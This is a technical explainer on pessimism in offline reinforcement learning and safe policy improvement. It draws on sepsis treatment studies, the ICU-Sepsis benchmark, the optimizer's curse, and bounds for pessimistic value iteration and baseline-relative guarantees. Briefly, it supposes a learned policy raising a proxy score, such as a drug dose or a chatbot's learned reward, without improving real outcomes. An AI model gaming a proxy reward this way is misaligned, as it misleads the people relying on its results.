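# Pessimism under distribution shift as a principle for safe policy improvement

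## What is pessimism, and what would count as a safe improvement?

Pessimism means judging each option by the worst outcome that limited evidence still allows, then choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. It matters most in offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns how to act from records of past decisions, without trying anything out. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, explain why one would accept this limitation. In clinical trials, recommendation systems and online education, the environment includes people, who are hard to simulate accurately, and an algorithm that experiments on them before it has learned much can harm them. Chatbot developers face a related problem when they train a language model against a learned score of answer quality, because that score is based on a finite set of human judgments.

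### A treatment rule learned from hospital records

Doctors treat septic shock, a life-threatening complication of infection, with norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure. Guidelines suggest considering a second drug, vasopressin, when the pressure stays low, but no randomized trial has settled when to start it. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, used reinforcement learning to derive a starting rule from the records of 3,608 patients at five California hospitals. They then compared the rule with clinicians' decisions for 10,217 patients elsewhere in the United States. The clinicians gave vasopressin to 31% of those patients, whereas 87% would have received it under the rule. Where the clinicians' choices agreed with the rule, the adjusted odds of death in hospital were 19% lower.

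The study used only existing records and did not try the rule on new patients. Natalie Achamallah, a critical-care physician, warned in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* that the result does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. A hospital considering the rule therefore has to decide what it can justifiably conclude from the records.

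Most of the vocabulary fits this case. The *state* is the recorded situation at the time of a decision: vital signs, laboratory results, current organ support. The *action* here is to start vasopressin or not, once an hour. A *policy*, written $\pi$, gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each action $a$ in each state $s$. A *reward* $r$ is a number that scores each step, and Kalimouttou and colleagues built theirs from in-hospital mortality, blood lactate, blood pressure, an organ-failure score and the norepinephrine dose. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the whole course of treatment, with later rewards shrunk by a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The *value function* is the expected return from a given state when the policy makes every decision. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a sum that,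 written out term by term, is

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots \;\middle|\; \text{start in } s \,\right].$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. Averaging over the starting states gives $J(\pi)$, the value of the policy. The discount factor determines how much later rewards count. At the study's setting of 0.99 per hour, a reward five days away counts for about 30% of an immediate one, compared with about 0.2% at 0.95. When the researchers tried 0.95, the association with mortality weakened to an odds ratio of 0.91, with a confidence interval that included no effect.

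The *behavior policy* is the one that generated the records, in this case the clinicians' habits. The *baseline policy* is the one now in use, which a new policy should improve on. The two are often the same, but they differ if practice has changed since the hospital collected its data. A language model is also a policy, with the prompt as the state and the response as the action. Developers usually keep a fixed copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, called the *reference model*, and penalize the trained model for departing from it.

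*Coverage* is how well the data represent the states and actions that a given policy would produce. Chi and colleagues measure it by dividing the share of time a policy spends on each state–action pair by that pair's share of the data, then taking the largest result. If a policy spends 10% of its time on a pair that makes up 0.1% of the records, the ratio is at least 100, and if the records never contain that pair, the ratio is infinite. *Single-policy coverage* requires a finite, preferably small, ratio only for the policy the learner is compared with. *All-policy coverage* requires it for every policy the learner might choose, which real records seldom provide.

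### Three gaps between evidence and deployment

A new policy acts differently from the one that generated the data, which leads to different situations; this is called *policy-induced shift*. Among the 2,362 patients who received vasopressin and for whom the vasopressin rule also recommended it at some point, only 14% received it in the hour the rule recommended. For the rest, the rule's value depends on decisions that clinicians did not make for them.

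*Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) shows how much estimated survival can depend on such decisions. It studies ICU-Sepsis, a benchmark that condenses intensive-care records into 713 patient states and 25 treatments. Only 2,238 of the 17,825 possible state-treatment pairs have enough records to estimate what happens next, so the benchmark has to rely on an assumption for the other 87%. If a rare treatment works like the average of the common ones in the same state, the clinicians' policy has a survival rate of 0.78. If every rare treatment leads to death, the rate is 0.42. The assumption affects even the clinicians' policy because it includes at least one rare treatment in 48% of simulated hospital stays. For a policy that picks treatments at random, the same change lowers the rate from 0.78 to 0.01. Nobody thinks that all rare treatments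 are fatal, but the benchmark's estimates can't determine which number in between is right.

*Environment shift* is a change in the world between data collection and deployment, and it would occur even if the new policy copied the old one. A ward may start to admit sicker patients, or a new antibiotic may change the course of the disease, so that the same action in the same state has different consequences. The vasopressin rule came from one Californian health system. In-hospital mortality in the three outside datasets ranged from 28% to 43%, and none covered a low- or middle-income country. More Californian records would make estimates for Californian patients more precise but would do little to address environment shift.

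The remaining gap is between the *proxy reward*, which is the score the learner optimizes, and the true reward, which is what people want. Vasopressin tends to reduce the need for norepinephrine, and the norepinephrine dose was part of the score, so a rule that starts vasopressin often could raise its score without saving anyone. This has not been proven, and the rule also did better on the mortality component alone. But when Kalimouttou and colleagues weighted every component of the reward equally, the results were no longer statistically significant. For a chatbot, the proxy is usually a model fitted to people's choices between pairs of answers, and it can be wrong about answers unlike those that people compared.

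Medical records also omit some of what doctors act on, such as the source of an infection, so treated and untreated patients may differ in ways that no adjustment can remove. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, a study of steroid treatment, uses conservative Q-learning, a pessimistic algorithm that lowers the estimated values of poorly supported actions, but warns that the method cannot remove this kind of bias. In the vasopressin study, an unrecorded factor could explain the whole result if it were associated with both agreement with the rule and mortality by a ratio of about 1.46, which is a fairly modest association.

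### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Suppose a hospital has given a standard drug to 1,000 patients and 70% recovered. It has also tried ten other drugs on four patients each, and each drug actually cures half the patients who take it. Each of these drugs has a 5/16 chance of showing at least three recoveries among its four patients. The chance that at least one of the ten appears to beat 70% is therefore $1 - (11/16)^{10}$, or about 98%. A hospital that picks the drug with the highest observed rate will almost certainly give up a drug that cures 70% of patients for one that cures 50%.

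Decision analysts know this as the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their correction to *The Optimizer's Curse*, give figures for a choice among three options whose estimates are each right on average, with a standard error of 1. If all three are equally good, the highest estimate overstates the truth by 0.85 on average. If the true values lie one unit apart, the overstatement is 0.54 and the choice is correct 73% of the time; at three units it is 0.07 and 98%. (Their original paper had put the one-unit figure at 0.22, because of an error in the simulation.)

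The bias follows from Jensen's inequality, as *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) explains for the mirror-image case of minimizing a cost. If each estimate $\hat X_i$ has the true value $X_i$ as its mean, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_i \hat X_i\right] \;\ge\; \max_i \mathbb{E}\left[\hat X_i\right] \;=\; \max_i X_i .$$

On average, the highest estimate is at least as high as the true value of the best option, and the option with the highest estimate may not be the best one. *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes the same effect for policies, where the highest estimated value is biased upward at any fixed sample size, even when the evaluation method is unbiased.

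*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, points out that an inflated estimate doesn't necessarily lead to a bad decision. When the estimates are all equally noisy and nothing else distinguishes the options, the option with the highest estimate is still the sensible pick, and the only mistake is to believe the estimate. The choice itself goes wrong when the noise is uneven, as with the ten drugs, because extreme estimates come mostly from the options with the least data. The noise is uneven in offline learning because the behavior policy tried some actions thousands of times and others hardly at all.

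Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, add that underestimates do little harm as long as one good option is scored fairly, whereas a single large overestimate can cause the wrong option to be chosen. They also argue that in most real tasks bad policies vastly outnumber good ones and the data leave most policies uncertain, so a policy that wins by mistake is probably a bad one. This argument is plausible but unproven, and it fits the overestimation often seen in deep reinforcement learning. The problem is worse when decisions are made in sequence. Standard algorithms estimate an action's value by adding the immediate reward to the highest estimated value among the next actions, so they favor overestimates at every step.

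### Three forms of pessimism

The most direct remedy is to subtract a margin for error before comparing:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi} \left\{ \hat J(\pi) - b(\pi) \right\}.$$

Here $\hat J(\pi)$ is the estimated value of a policy and $b(\pi)$ is large where the data are scarce. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) calls this kind of pessimism the generic recipe for offline decisions, both within and outside reinforcement learning. Algorithms commonly apply the margin to each state–action pair, and it shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of records. In the drug example, take a margin of $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ patients. A drug given to four patients, all of whom recovered, scores $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, while the standard drug scores $0.70 - 0.03 = 0.67$ and is still chosen. A lower-bound theorem makes precise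 when subtracting the margin helps.

Developers of language models more often penalize distance from the reference model:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi} \left\{ \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[ r(x,y) \right] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[ \mathrm{KL}\left( \pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x) \right) \right] \right\}.$$

In this formula, $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a response and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of the new model's probability to the reference's, averaged over the new model's responses. If the new model always gives a response that the reference gave 1% of the time, the divergence is $\ln 100$, or about 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Distance from the reference is a rough substitute for uncertainty. Buckman and colleagues point out that a related penalty, which measures distance differently,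 is the same whether there are many records of an unusual action or none, and that such a method may not reach the best policy even with unlimited data.

The last form asks for the policy with the best worst case over a set of possible worlds:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \min_{M \in \mathcal{U}} \; J_M(\pi).$$

Each $M$ is one account of how the world responds to actions, $J_M(\pi)$ is the policy's value if that account is true, and $\mathcal{U}$ is the *ambiguity set*. A common choice is every model within some distance, the *radius*, of a best estimate. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2021) cites a 1989 result from decision theory, in which Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms ranks choices by their worst expected utility over a set. In ICU-Sepsis, an extreme case, assuming that every rare treatment kills gives the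 worst value over all models that agree with the well-recorded treatments, so 0.42 is the clinicians' worst case.

These forms overlap, since an estimate minus its margin for error is the lowest value in a confidence interval, but each suits a different gap best. A margin for error accounts for scarce data, and therefore for policy-induced shift. An ambiguity set can also include worlds that the data never sampled, provided its designer adds them. The KL penalty is the usual defense against a faulty proxy reward.

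### Four meanings of "safe"

Steier (2025) writes in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that nobody should deploy a policy learned from hospital records without certifying, at a stated confidence, that it improves on the status quo. That is one reasonable standard of safety, but "safe" can also refer to other kinds of results that researchers prove.

| Guarantee | What holds | In symbols |
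|---|---|---|
| Baseline | With high probability, the new policy is at most a stated margin $\zeta$ worse than the baseline | $J(\hat\pi) \ge J(\pi_{\mathrm{base}}) - \zeta$ |
| Comparator | With high probability, the new policy is nearly as good as any policy $\pi_c$ that the data cover well | $J(\hat\pi) \ge J(\pi_c) - \varepsilon(\pi_c)$ |
| Worst-case | The policy earns at least $v$ in every world in the ambiguity set | $J_M(\hat\pi) \ge v$ for all $M \in \mathcal{U}$ |
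| Precedent | With high probability, the agent does not cause a kind of event that has never happened before | $\Pr(\text{agent causes an unprecedented event}) \le \delta$ |

The error $\varepsilon(\pi_c)$ in the comparator guarantee grows as coverage of $\pi_c$ gets worse, so the guarantee is uninformative when the data barely represent the comparator. If the baseline generated the data, it is a well-covered comparator, and with enough records the new policy cannot perform much worse than the baseline. Algorithms designed for safe policy improvement aim to make the bound on this shortfall small and explicit.

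In ICU-Sepsis, a policy can meet one of these standards and miss another. The best policy that uses only well-recorded treatments has a survival rate of 0.875 whatever outcomes we assume for the rare treatments, so it satisfies a worst-case guarantee at that level. But clinicians do use the rare treatments, and if those treatments are excellent, the clinicians' survival rate is 0.892. The policy would then be worse than the baseline, and a hospital that switched to it would lose patients it now saves. A real hospital could reduce the uncertainty by counting its own survivors, but the benchmark's released estimates don't settle whether the policy is better than the baseline.

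The precedent guarantee is also independent of the others. Suppose a policy raises average survival but, for one patient in ten thousand, combines two drugs that no doctor has combined before and causes a new kind of fatal reaction. It passes the baseline test and fails the precedent test. A policy that always picks the worst of the familiar treatments fails the baseline test because more patients die, but passes the precedent test because it causes nothing new.

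All four guarantees cover only what the reward or the definition of an event captures. In ICU-Sepsis, the reward is 1 for survival and 0 for death, so a patient who leaves with lasting brain damage counts the same as one who recovers fully. Kalimouttou and colleagues had no data on survivors' later cognitive or physical condition, so a guarantee about their reward would give no information about it. The precedent guarantee doesn't require a reward, but someone must decide when two events are of the same kind. If "death during treatment" is a single kind, it has many precedents, so the guarantee rules out no deaths. But if every detail of a case matters, every event is unprecedented and the agent can do nothing.

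## Why does acting on a lower bound help?

Suppose a clinic has given treatment A to 1,000 patients, of whom 60% recovered, and treatment B to four patients, of whom three recovered. A greedy clinic picks the treatment with the higher average, which is B. A pessimistic clinic first works out how low each true recovery rate could plausibly be. Hoeffding's inequality provides a bound for any $n$ independent outcomes between 0 and 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

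$$\mu \;\ge\; \hat\mu - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\mu$ is the true mean and $\hat\mu$ the observed average. At 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$) the margin is 0.04 for A and 0.61 for B. The lower bounds are therefore about 0.56 and 0.14, and the pessimist picks A. More evidence could change this. With 30 recoveries among 40 patients on B the pessimist would still choose A, but with 33 among 44 the choice would switch to B.

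The pessimist's choice, A, has the advantage that its recovery rate is very probably at least 56%, whereas the evidence on B is compatible with a rate as low as 14%. But B is arguably the better bet, because someone who considered every recovery rate for B equally likely before the trials should now put the chance that B beats 60% at about 66%.

### The proof

Let $L(\pi)$ be an estimate that is no higher than the true value $J(\pi)$ for any policy, and let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest $L$. Then for any comparator $\pi_c$,

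$$J(\pi_c) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi_c) - L(\hat\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi_c) - L(\pi_c).$$

The first inequality holds because $L(\hat\pi) \le J(\hat\pi)$, and the second because $\hat\pi$ maximizes $L$. The loss against the comparator is therefore at most the amount by which $L$ underestimates the comparator's value. Errors on all other policies do not affect this bound, and nobody has to know in advance which comparator is good.

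If $L$ is an estimate $\hat J$ minus a margin $b$, and $\hat J$ is within $b$ of the truth in both directions, the loss against $\pi_c$ is at most $2b(\pi_c)$. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* gives this version in a footnote, calls it folklore, and notes that it holds for any choice based on data, whatever the structure of the problem. In the clinic, the pessimist can lose at most 0.08 against A. The bound against B is 1.22, which guarantees nothing, because two recovery rates cannot differ by more than 1.

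For the greedy rule, the same reasoning gives a loss of at most $b(\pi_c) + b(\hat\pi)$. The second term is the margin on whatever policy the rule ends up choosing, and a greedy rule tends to choose policies with large errors. To rule out a large loss in advance, one would need accurate estimates for every policy. Buckman and colleagues prove a bound for everything between the two rules. If an algorithm subtracts only a fraction $\alpha$ of the margin, then

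$$J(\pi_c) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; (1+\alpha)\, b(\pi_c) + (1-\alpha)\, \max_{\pi} b(\pi).$$

With A as the comparator, the bound is 0.65 for the greedy rule ($\alpha = 0$), 0.36 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0.08 for full pessimism ($\alpha = 1$). Full pessimism doubles the first term, so it isn't always best. Buckman and colleagues expect the best $\alpha$ to lie between 0 and 1.

They also give a more extreme version of the ten-drug example. One option pays off 99% of the time and has 10,000 trials, while 999 others pay off 1% of the time and have one trial each. A greedy rule has about a 99.996% chance of choosing one of the others instead of the good option. Sequential problems can resemble this contrived-looking example because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. With two actions in each of ten states, there are 1,024 deterministic policies, and the records may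 cover only a few of them well.

The margin has to depend on the evidence. Subtracting 0.61 from the estimates for both treatments in the clinic would leave B ahead, and it would make the bound worse by badly underestimating A's value.

### Pessimistic value iteration

When decisions come in sequence, there are usually too many policies to score one by one. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, subtract a margin at each decision instead. Their setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and action. Each episode has $H$ steps, and each step pays between 0 and 1. Their algorithm, *pessimistic value iteration*, starts at the last step and works backwards. Write $\hat V_{h+1}(s')$ for the estimated value of being in state $s'$ at the next step, which is zero after the last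 one. At step $h$, the algorithm does the following:

1. For each state $s$ and action $a$, it estimates the immediate reward plus the average of $\hat V_{h+1}$ over the next states.
2. It computes an error bar $\Gamma_h(s,a)$, which is large where relevant records are scarce.
3. It subtracts the error bar from the estimate and clips the result to the range from 0 to $H-h+1$, the most that the remaining steps could pay. This gives $\hat Q_h(s,a)$.
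4. In each state it selects the action with the highest $\hat Q_h$, stores that number as $\hat V_h(s)$, and moves back one step.

Suppose a hospital makes two decisions per patient, only final recovery counts, and the pessimistic algorithm subtracts a margin of $1/\sqrt{n}$ from each estimate based on $n$ patients. On admission, 900 patients received drug X and went to ward W, where the usual treatment cured 70% of them. Another 400 received drug Y and went to ward Z, where the usual treatment cured about 40% of 396 patients and a new drug cured all four who took it. A greedy algorithm values ward Z at 1.0 and gives everyone Y. The pessimistic algorithm values ward Z at $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ and ward W at $0.70 - 0.03 = 0.67$. After it subtracts another margin for the first decision, X scores 0.63 and Y scores 0.45. Although 400 patients received Y, its score falls sharply because only four of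 them then took the new drug.

Jin and colleagues explain why this works by splitting the loss into three parts. Let $\iota_h(s,a)$ be the amount by which $\hat Q_h(s,a)$ falls short of the correct figure, which is the true expected reward plus the true average of $\hat V_{h+1}$. The loss against the optimal policy $\pi^*$ is then exactly

$$\underbrace{-\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\iota_h]}_{\text{spurious correlation}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\iota_h]}_{\text{intrinsic uncertainty}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\!\left[\textstyle\sum_a \hat Q_h(s_h,a)\left(\pi^*_h(a \mid s_h) - \hat\pi_h(a \mid s_h)\right)\right]}_{\text{optimization error}}.$$

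The spurious correlation arises because the same data determine both the errors and the policy. If the policy were independent of the errors, unbiased estimates would make this term zero on average. But a greedy algorithm is drawn to overestimated actions, where $\iota_h$ is negative, and the term becomes a loss. Subtracting a valid error bar keeps $\iota_h$ from ever being negative, so the term can no longer add to the loss. The optimization error cannot add to it either, because the algorithm always takes the action with the highest $\hat Q_h$. That leaves the intrinsic uncertainty, which depends only on the states and actions that the optimal policy would meet, and there $\iota_h$ is at most twice the error bar. Hence

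$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 2\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\, \Gamma_1(s_1,a_1) + \cdots + \Gamma_H(s_H,a_H) \,\big].$$

If X followed by the usual treatment is the best course in the hospital example, the bound is $2 \times (0.033 + 0.033)$, or about 0.13. If Y followed by the new drug is best, the bound is 1.1, and the hospital has no guarantee of coming close to the best course's results.

No algorithm can avoid the intrinsic uncertainty. Jin and colleagues prove this for *linear MDPs*, in which expected rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of $d$ known features $\phi(s,a)$. A regression then supplies the estimates, and the error bar is

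$$\Gamma_h(s,a) = \beta \sqrt{\phi(s,a)^{\top} \Lambda_h^{-1} \phi(s,a)}.$$

The matrix $\Lambda_h$ is the sum of $\phi\phi^{\top}$ over the records at step $h$, plus the identity matrix. With a separate feature for each state–action pair, the error bar for a pair with $N$ records is $\beta/\sqrt{N+1}$. The lower bound on loss uses the sum of the error bars along the optimal policy's path, with the factor $\beta$ removed. For any algorithm, there is a linear MDP and a dataset on which the expected ratio of the algorithm's loss to this sum is at least a fixed constant.

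The upper and lower bounds therefore match except for constants and $\beta$, but $\beta$ can be large. It grows in proportion to $dH$, which is 1,000 for a problem with 20 features and 50 steps. The bounds show that the loss must depend on how well the data cover the optimal policy, but they leave a wide range for its size.

### Covering one policy instead of all of them

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, express the same dependence through the coverage ratio, which is how often a policy uses a state–action pair divided by the pair's share of the data. In the clinic, A accounts for 1,000 of the 1,004 records, so the ratio is 1.004 for always choosing A and 251 for always choosing B. The relevant ratio is 251 for an algorithm that needs all-policy coverage, but only 1.004 for a pessimistic one that aims to do as well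 as A. Statistical error grows with the square root of the ratio, so the errors differ by a factor of about 16, as the two Hoeffding margins do.

Ratios for single state–action pairs are also much smaller than ratios for whole sequences of actions. Jiang and Xie describe an MDP with one state and two actions, where the behavior policy picks between them at random. For a policy that always takes the first action, the state–action ratio is 2 however long the episode lasts. An estimator that reweights whole episodes multiplies the ratios from each step, so after 20 steps the product is $2^{20}$, more than a million. Methods that estimate values state by state avoid this growth, but they rely on the assumption that the recorded state contains everything relevant to what happens next.

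The ratio for the optimal policy, $C^*$, also connects offline reinforcement learning with *imitation learning*, which simply copies the recorded decisions. If an expert made the records, $C^*$ is 1 and copying works very well: its error shrinks as $1/N$ with the number of records $N$. With more mixed data the usual rate is $1/\sqrt{N}$, so that 100 times as many records reduce the error only tenfold. A developer often doesn't know which kind of data they have. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that for problems with one decision per case and at least two types of case, a pessimistic algorithm adapts automatically. Up to constants and logarithms, its expected loss is at most

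$$\sqrt{\frac{S\,(C^*-1)}{N}} + \frac{S}{N},$$

where $S$ is the number of types. With 10 types and 10,000 records, this is 0.001 for $C^* = 1$, 0.011 for $C^* = 1.1$ and 0.033 for $C^* = 2$. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. The second term covers types for which the best action never appears in the records. The first vanishes for expert data because an action that greatly outnumbers its rivals has a much smaller margin, so the pessimist chooses it whatever the recorded rewards suggest. Where the records are more evenly divided, the rewards decide.

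Pessimism is less impressive when there is only one type of case. If the best action makes up more than half of the records, choosing the most common action fails with a probability that shrinks exponentially in $N$. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no setting of their pessimistic rule is optimal both in this situation and when the best action is rarer. With several types of case, however, the most common action can be wrong in some of them, so choosing it can leave a loss of at least $C^*-1$ even with unlimited data.

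For full MDPs, their upper and lower bounds differed by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ in the number of records needed, or 10,000 when $\gamma = 0.99$. Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, closed this gap with margins that take account of the estimated variance. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal value, their algorithm needs about

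$$\frac{S\,C^*}{(1-\gamma)^3\, \varepsilon^2}$$

records, and no algorithm can need fewer in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. Earlier methods reached this rate only after the dataset had passed a large minimum size. The requirement is still severe. For 713 states (the size of ICU-Sepsis), $C^* = 2$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and an error of 1% of the largest possible value, the formula gives about 1.4 billion records. Real problems may be far easier than the worst case, but a hospital could rarely use this theorem to certify a policy.

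Experiments support the general pattern. Buckman and colleagues collected 2,000 transitions on an 8-by-8 grid, using policies that ranged from random to optimal, and averaged results over 1,000 runs. Greedy learning performed worse when the data came from a nearly deterministic policy, and copying was only as good as the policy it copied. The method with margins based on record counts did best overall. But they chose the size of the margins by manual search, so the experiment tests the idea of acting on a lower bound more than it tests the exact bound.

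### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that $L$ is a lower bound, which requires the data to come from the same MDP in which the policy will act. Jin and colleagues call this condition *compliance*. People may have chosen the recorded actions in any way, even adversarially, as long as rewards and next states followed from those actions as they will in deployment. If a change in the disease reduces A's recovery rate to 40%, the clinic's lower bound of 0.56 is wrong. Unrecorded factors that influence both decisions and outcomes also violate compliance, so *Strategic Decision-Making in the Presence of Information Asymmetry* (Yu, Yang and Fan, 2022) corrects for them with a separate statistical technique before applying pessimism.

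The error bars must also hold for every option at once. A clinic that computes separate 95% bounds for 1,000 treatments should expect up to 50 of them to fail, and the bound for the treatment it selects could be one of them. Dividing the 5% failure probability among all the treatments fixes this but makes the margins about 1.8 times as wide.

In large state spaces there is no such simple correction, because an algorithm has to generalize from the states in the data to others. Jiang and Xie cite a 1996 result by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showing that a standard method for fitting value functions can diverge even with unlimited data, exact optimization and a one-parameter family of functions that contains the right answer. The usual remedy is to assume *Bellman completeness*, which means that applying the one-step update in value iteration to any function in the family gives a function that is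 also in the family. Adding functions to a family can destroy this property, so a more flexible model isn't necessarily safer. In 2020, Buckman and colleagues knew of no error bar for neural networks except the trivial one, which assumes the largest possible error.

Finally, the records must contain the true reward, because a lower bound on a proxy such as blood pressure or a chatbot's learned score is not a lower bound on how well patients or users fare.

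### Can optimism do equally well?

None of this proves that pessimism beats every other rule, and *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* shows that by one common standard it doesn't. The paper studies *bandits*, problems with a single decision among $k$ options, or arms, where arm $i$ has $n_i$ records. It compares rules that choose the arm with the highest

$$\hat\mu_i + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}}.$$

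Here a negative $\alpha$ means pessimism, zero gives the greedy rule, and a positive $\alpha$ means optimism, or acting on the upper bound. Optimism makes sense when a program can learn by trying uncertain options, which an offline learner cannot do. The paper measures *regret*, the gap between the best arm's true mean and that of the chosen arm. For any rule, the worst expected regret over all problems with the given record counts is at least a constant times $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of records for the least-tried arm. Every rule in the family, with $\alpha$ anywhere between the pessimistic and the optimistic confidence bound, achieves this up to a logarithmic factor, so all of them are nearly *minimax optimal*, meaning that no other rule has a much better worst case.

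This happens because the worst case includes problems where the least-tried arm is the best. In the clinic, $n_{\min}$ is 4, and a million more patients on A would not improve the pessimist's worst case, since B might still be excellent.

Rashidinejad and colleagues reach a different conclusion because they consider only problems in which the data cover the best arm. They prove that for any number of records $N$ from 500 up, there is a problem in this class where the best arm accounts for more than 90% of the data and the greedy rule still has an expected loss of nearly 0.3. The pessimist's loss in this class shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$. The two results are compatible, and the disagreement is about which problems a learner should guard against.

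The bandit paper proves that no offline rule is close to the best possible on every individual problem, even with two arms, so this standard cannot settle the question. A rule that favours one arm does better when that arm is superior, and no single rule can match both the rule that favours the first arm and the rule that favours the second. The ratio between its regret and the better rule's can grow without limit. In the problems that the proof uses, however, both regrets shrink exponentially as data accumulate, so the ratio can be huge even when both losses are negligible.

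The paper does find a criterion that favors pessimism. It divides the regret on each problem by how hard it would be to estimate the best arm's value if we knew which arm was best. The pessimistic rule keeps this ratio within a factor of about $\sqrt{\log n}$, where $n$ is the total number of records, while the ratios for the greedy and optimistic rules can grow without limit even after allowing for that factor. The criterion gives a loss more weight when the clinic's best treatment is A, whose value is easy to estimate, than when it is B, whose value is hard to estimate from four patients. Someone who cares equally about both kinds of loss has no reason to accept that weighting.

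Another, more practical argument for pessimism depends on how the data were collected. Suppose chance alone determines which arms have many records. With two arms, pessimism and optimism are equally likely to have the better regret bound. With ten arms, five of them well tried, pessimism has the better bound at least 99.6% of the time, because it needs only one good arm among those five, whereas optimism needs enough records of every bad arm to rule it out. Simulations of the actual regret show the same trend as the number of arms grows. Records of competent decisions should favor pessimism even more, since they will contain many good actions. But if doctors have consistently avoided the best drug, a pessimistic algorithm will avoid it too.

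## When can a new policy be guaranteed to do no worse than the old one?

A hospital with a working treatment policy may care less about finding the best possible policy than about not making things worse. The baseline guarantee expresses this aim, and *safe policy improvement* is the problem of meeting it. From a fixed dataset, an algorithm has to produce a policy $\hat\pi$ for which

$$\Pr\big( J(\hat\pi) \ge J(\pi_{\mathrm{base}}) - \zeta \big) \ge 1 - \delta .$$

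Here $\delta$ limits the probability that the dataset leads to a policy worse than the baseline by more than the margin $\zeta$. Suppose $J$ is the survival rate, $\zeta = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$. Then at least 95% of the datasets the hospital could have collected must lead to a policy with at most one more death per 100 patients than the baseline. Returning the baseline every time satisfies this condition, so an algorithm is useful only if it also finds improvements.

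Pessimism in its general form already provides such a guarantee, because the loss against any comparator is at most twice that comparator's margin for error. But the old policy's margin includes uncertainty about decisions that the new policy would not change. If a hospital changes the treatment only of patients with kidney failure, its uncertainty about other patients affects both policies equally and cancels out when they are compared. Most methods for safe policy improvement try to use this fact, though one of the earliest instead tests the new policy before anyone uses it.

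### Testing a candidate on held-out records

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) treat the problem as a statistical test. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, describe the method and use it as a competitor to their own. It trains a candidate policy on one part of the records and uses the rest to compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's value. Since the held-out records come from the baseline, the method reweights them by *importance sampling*, which multiplies the return of each recorded episode by

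$$\prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(a_t \mid s_t)} .$$

Suppose a clinic gives drug B to a randomly chosen 20% of its patients and drug A to the others, and 53% of all patients recover. Among 1,000 held-out patients, 200 received B and 130 of these recovered. To evaluate the policy of giving everyone B, the clinic weights each patient on B by $1/0.2 = 5$ and each patient on A by zero. The estimated recovery rate is $5 \times 130 / 1{,}000 = 0.65$, with a 95% lower bound of about 0.56. This is above the current rate of 0.53, so the new policy passes. With 100 patients in the same proportions, the bound would be 0.37, and the clinic would keep its current policy.

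The test needs no model of how a patient's condition develops, so it also works with infinitely many states. But like any method that reweights whole episodes, it works poorly on long ones. If the candidate departs from the baseline in this way at five decisions in a row, only about one record in 3,125 counts. In Laroche and colleagues' implementation, a bound that holds without further assumptions was too conservative to be useful. They used Student's t-test instead, which assumes that the average return is normally distributed, and the best compromise they found was a confidence level of only 10%.

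### Minimizing the worst loss against the baseline

Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow (2016) start from an ambiguity set $\mathcal{U}$ that contains the true model with probability at least $1-\delta$, as in a robust MDP. They look for the policy with the best worst-case *difference* from the baseline:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{M \in \mathcal{U}} \big\{ J_M(\pi) - J_M(\pi_{\mathrm{base}}) \big\}.$$

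The baseline scores zero in every model, so the highest-scoring policy scores at least zero. If the true model is in the set, this new policy is no worse than the baseline, and $\zeta$ can be zero.

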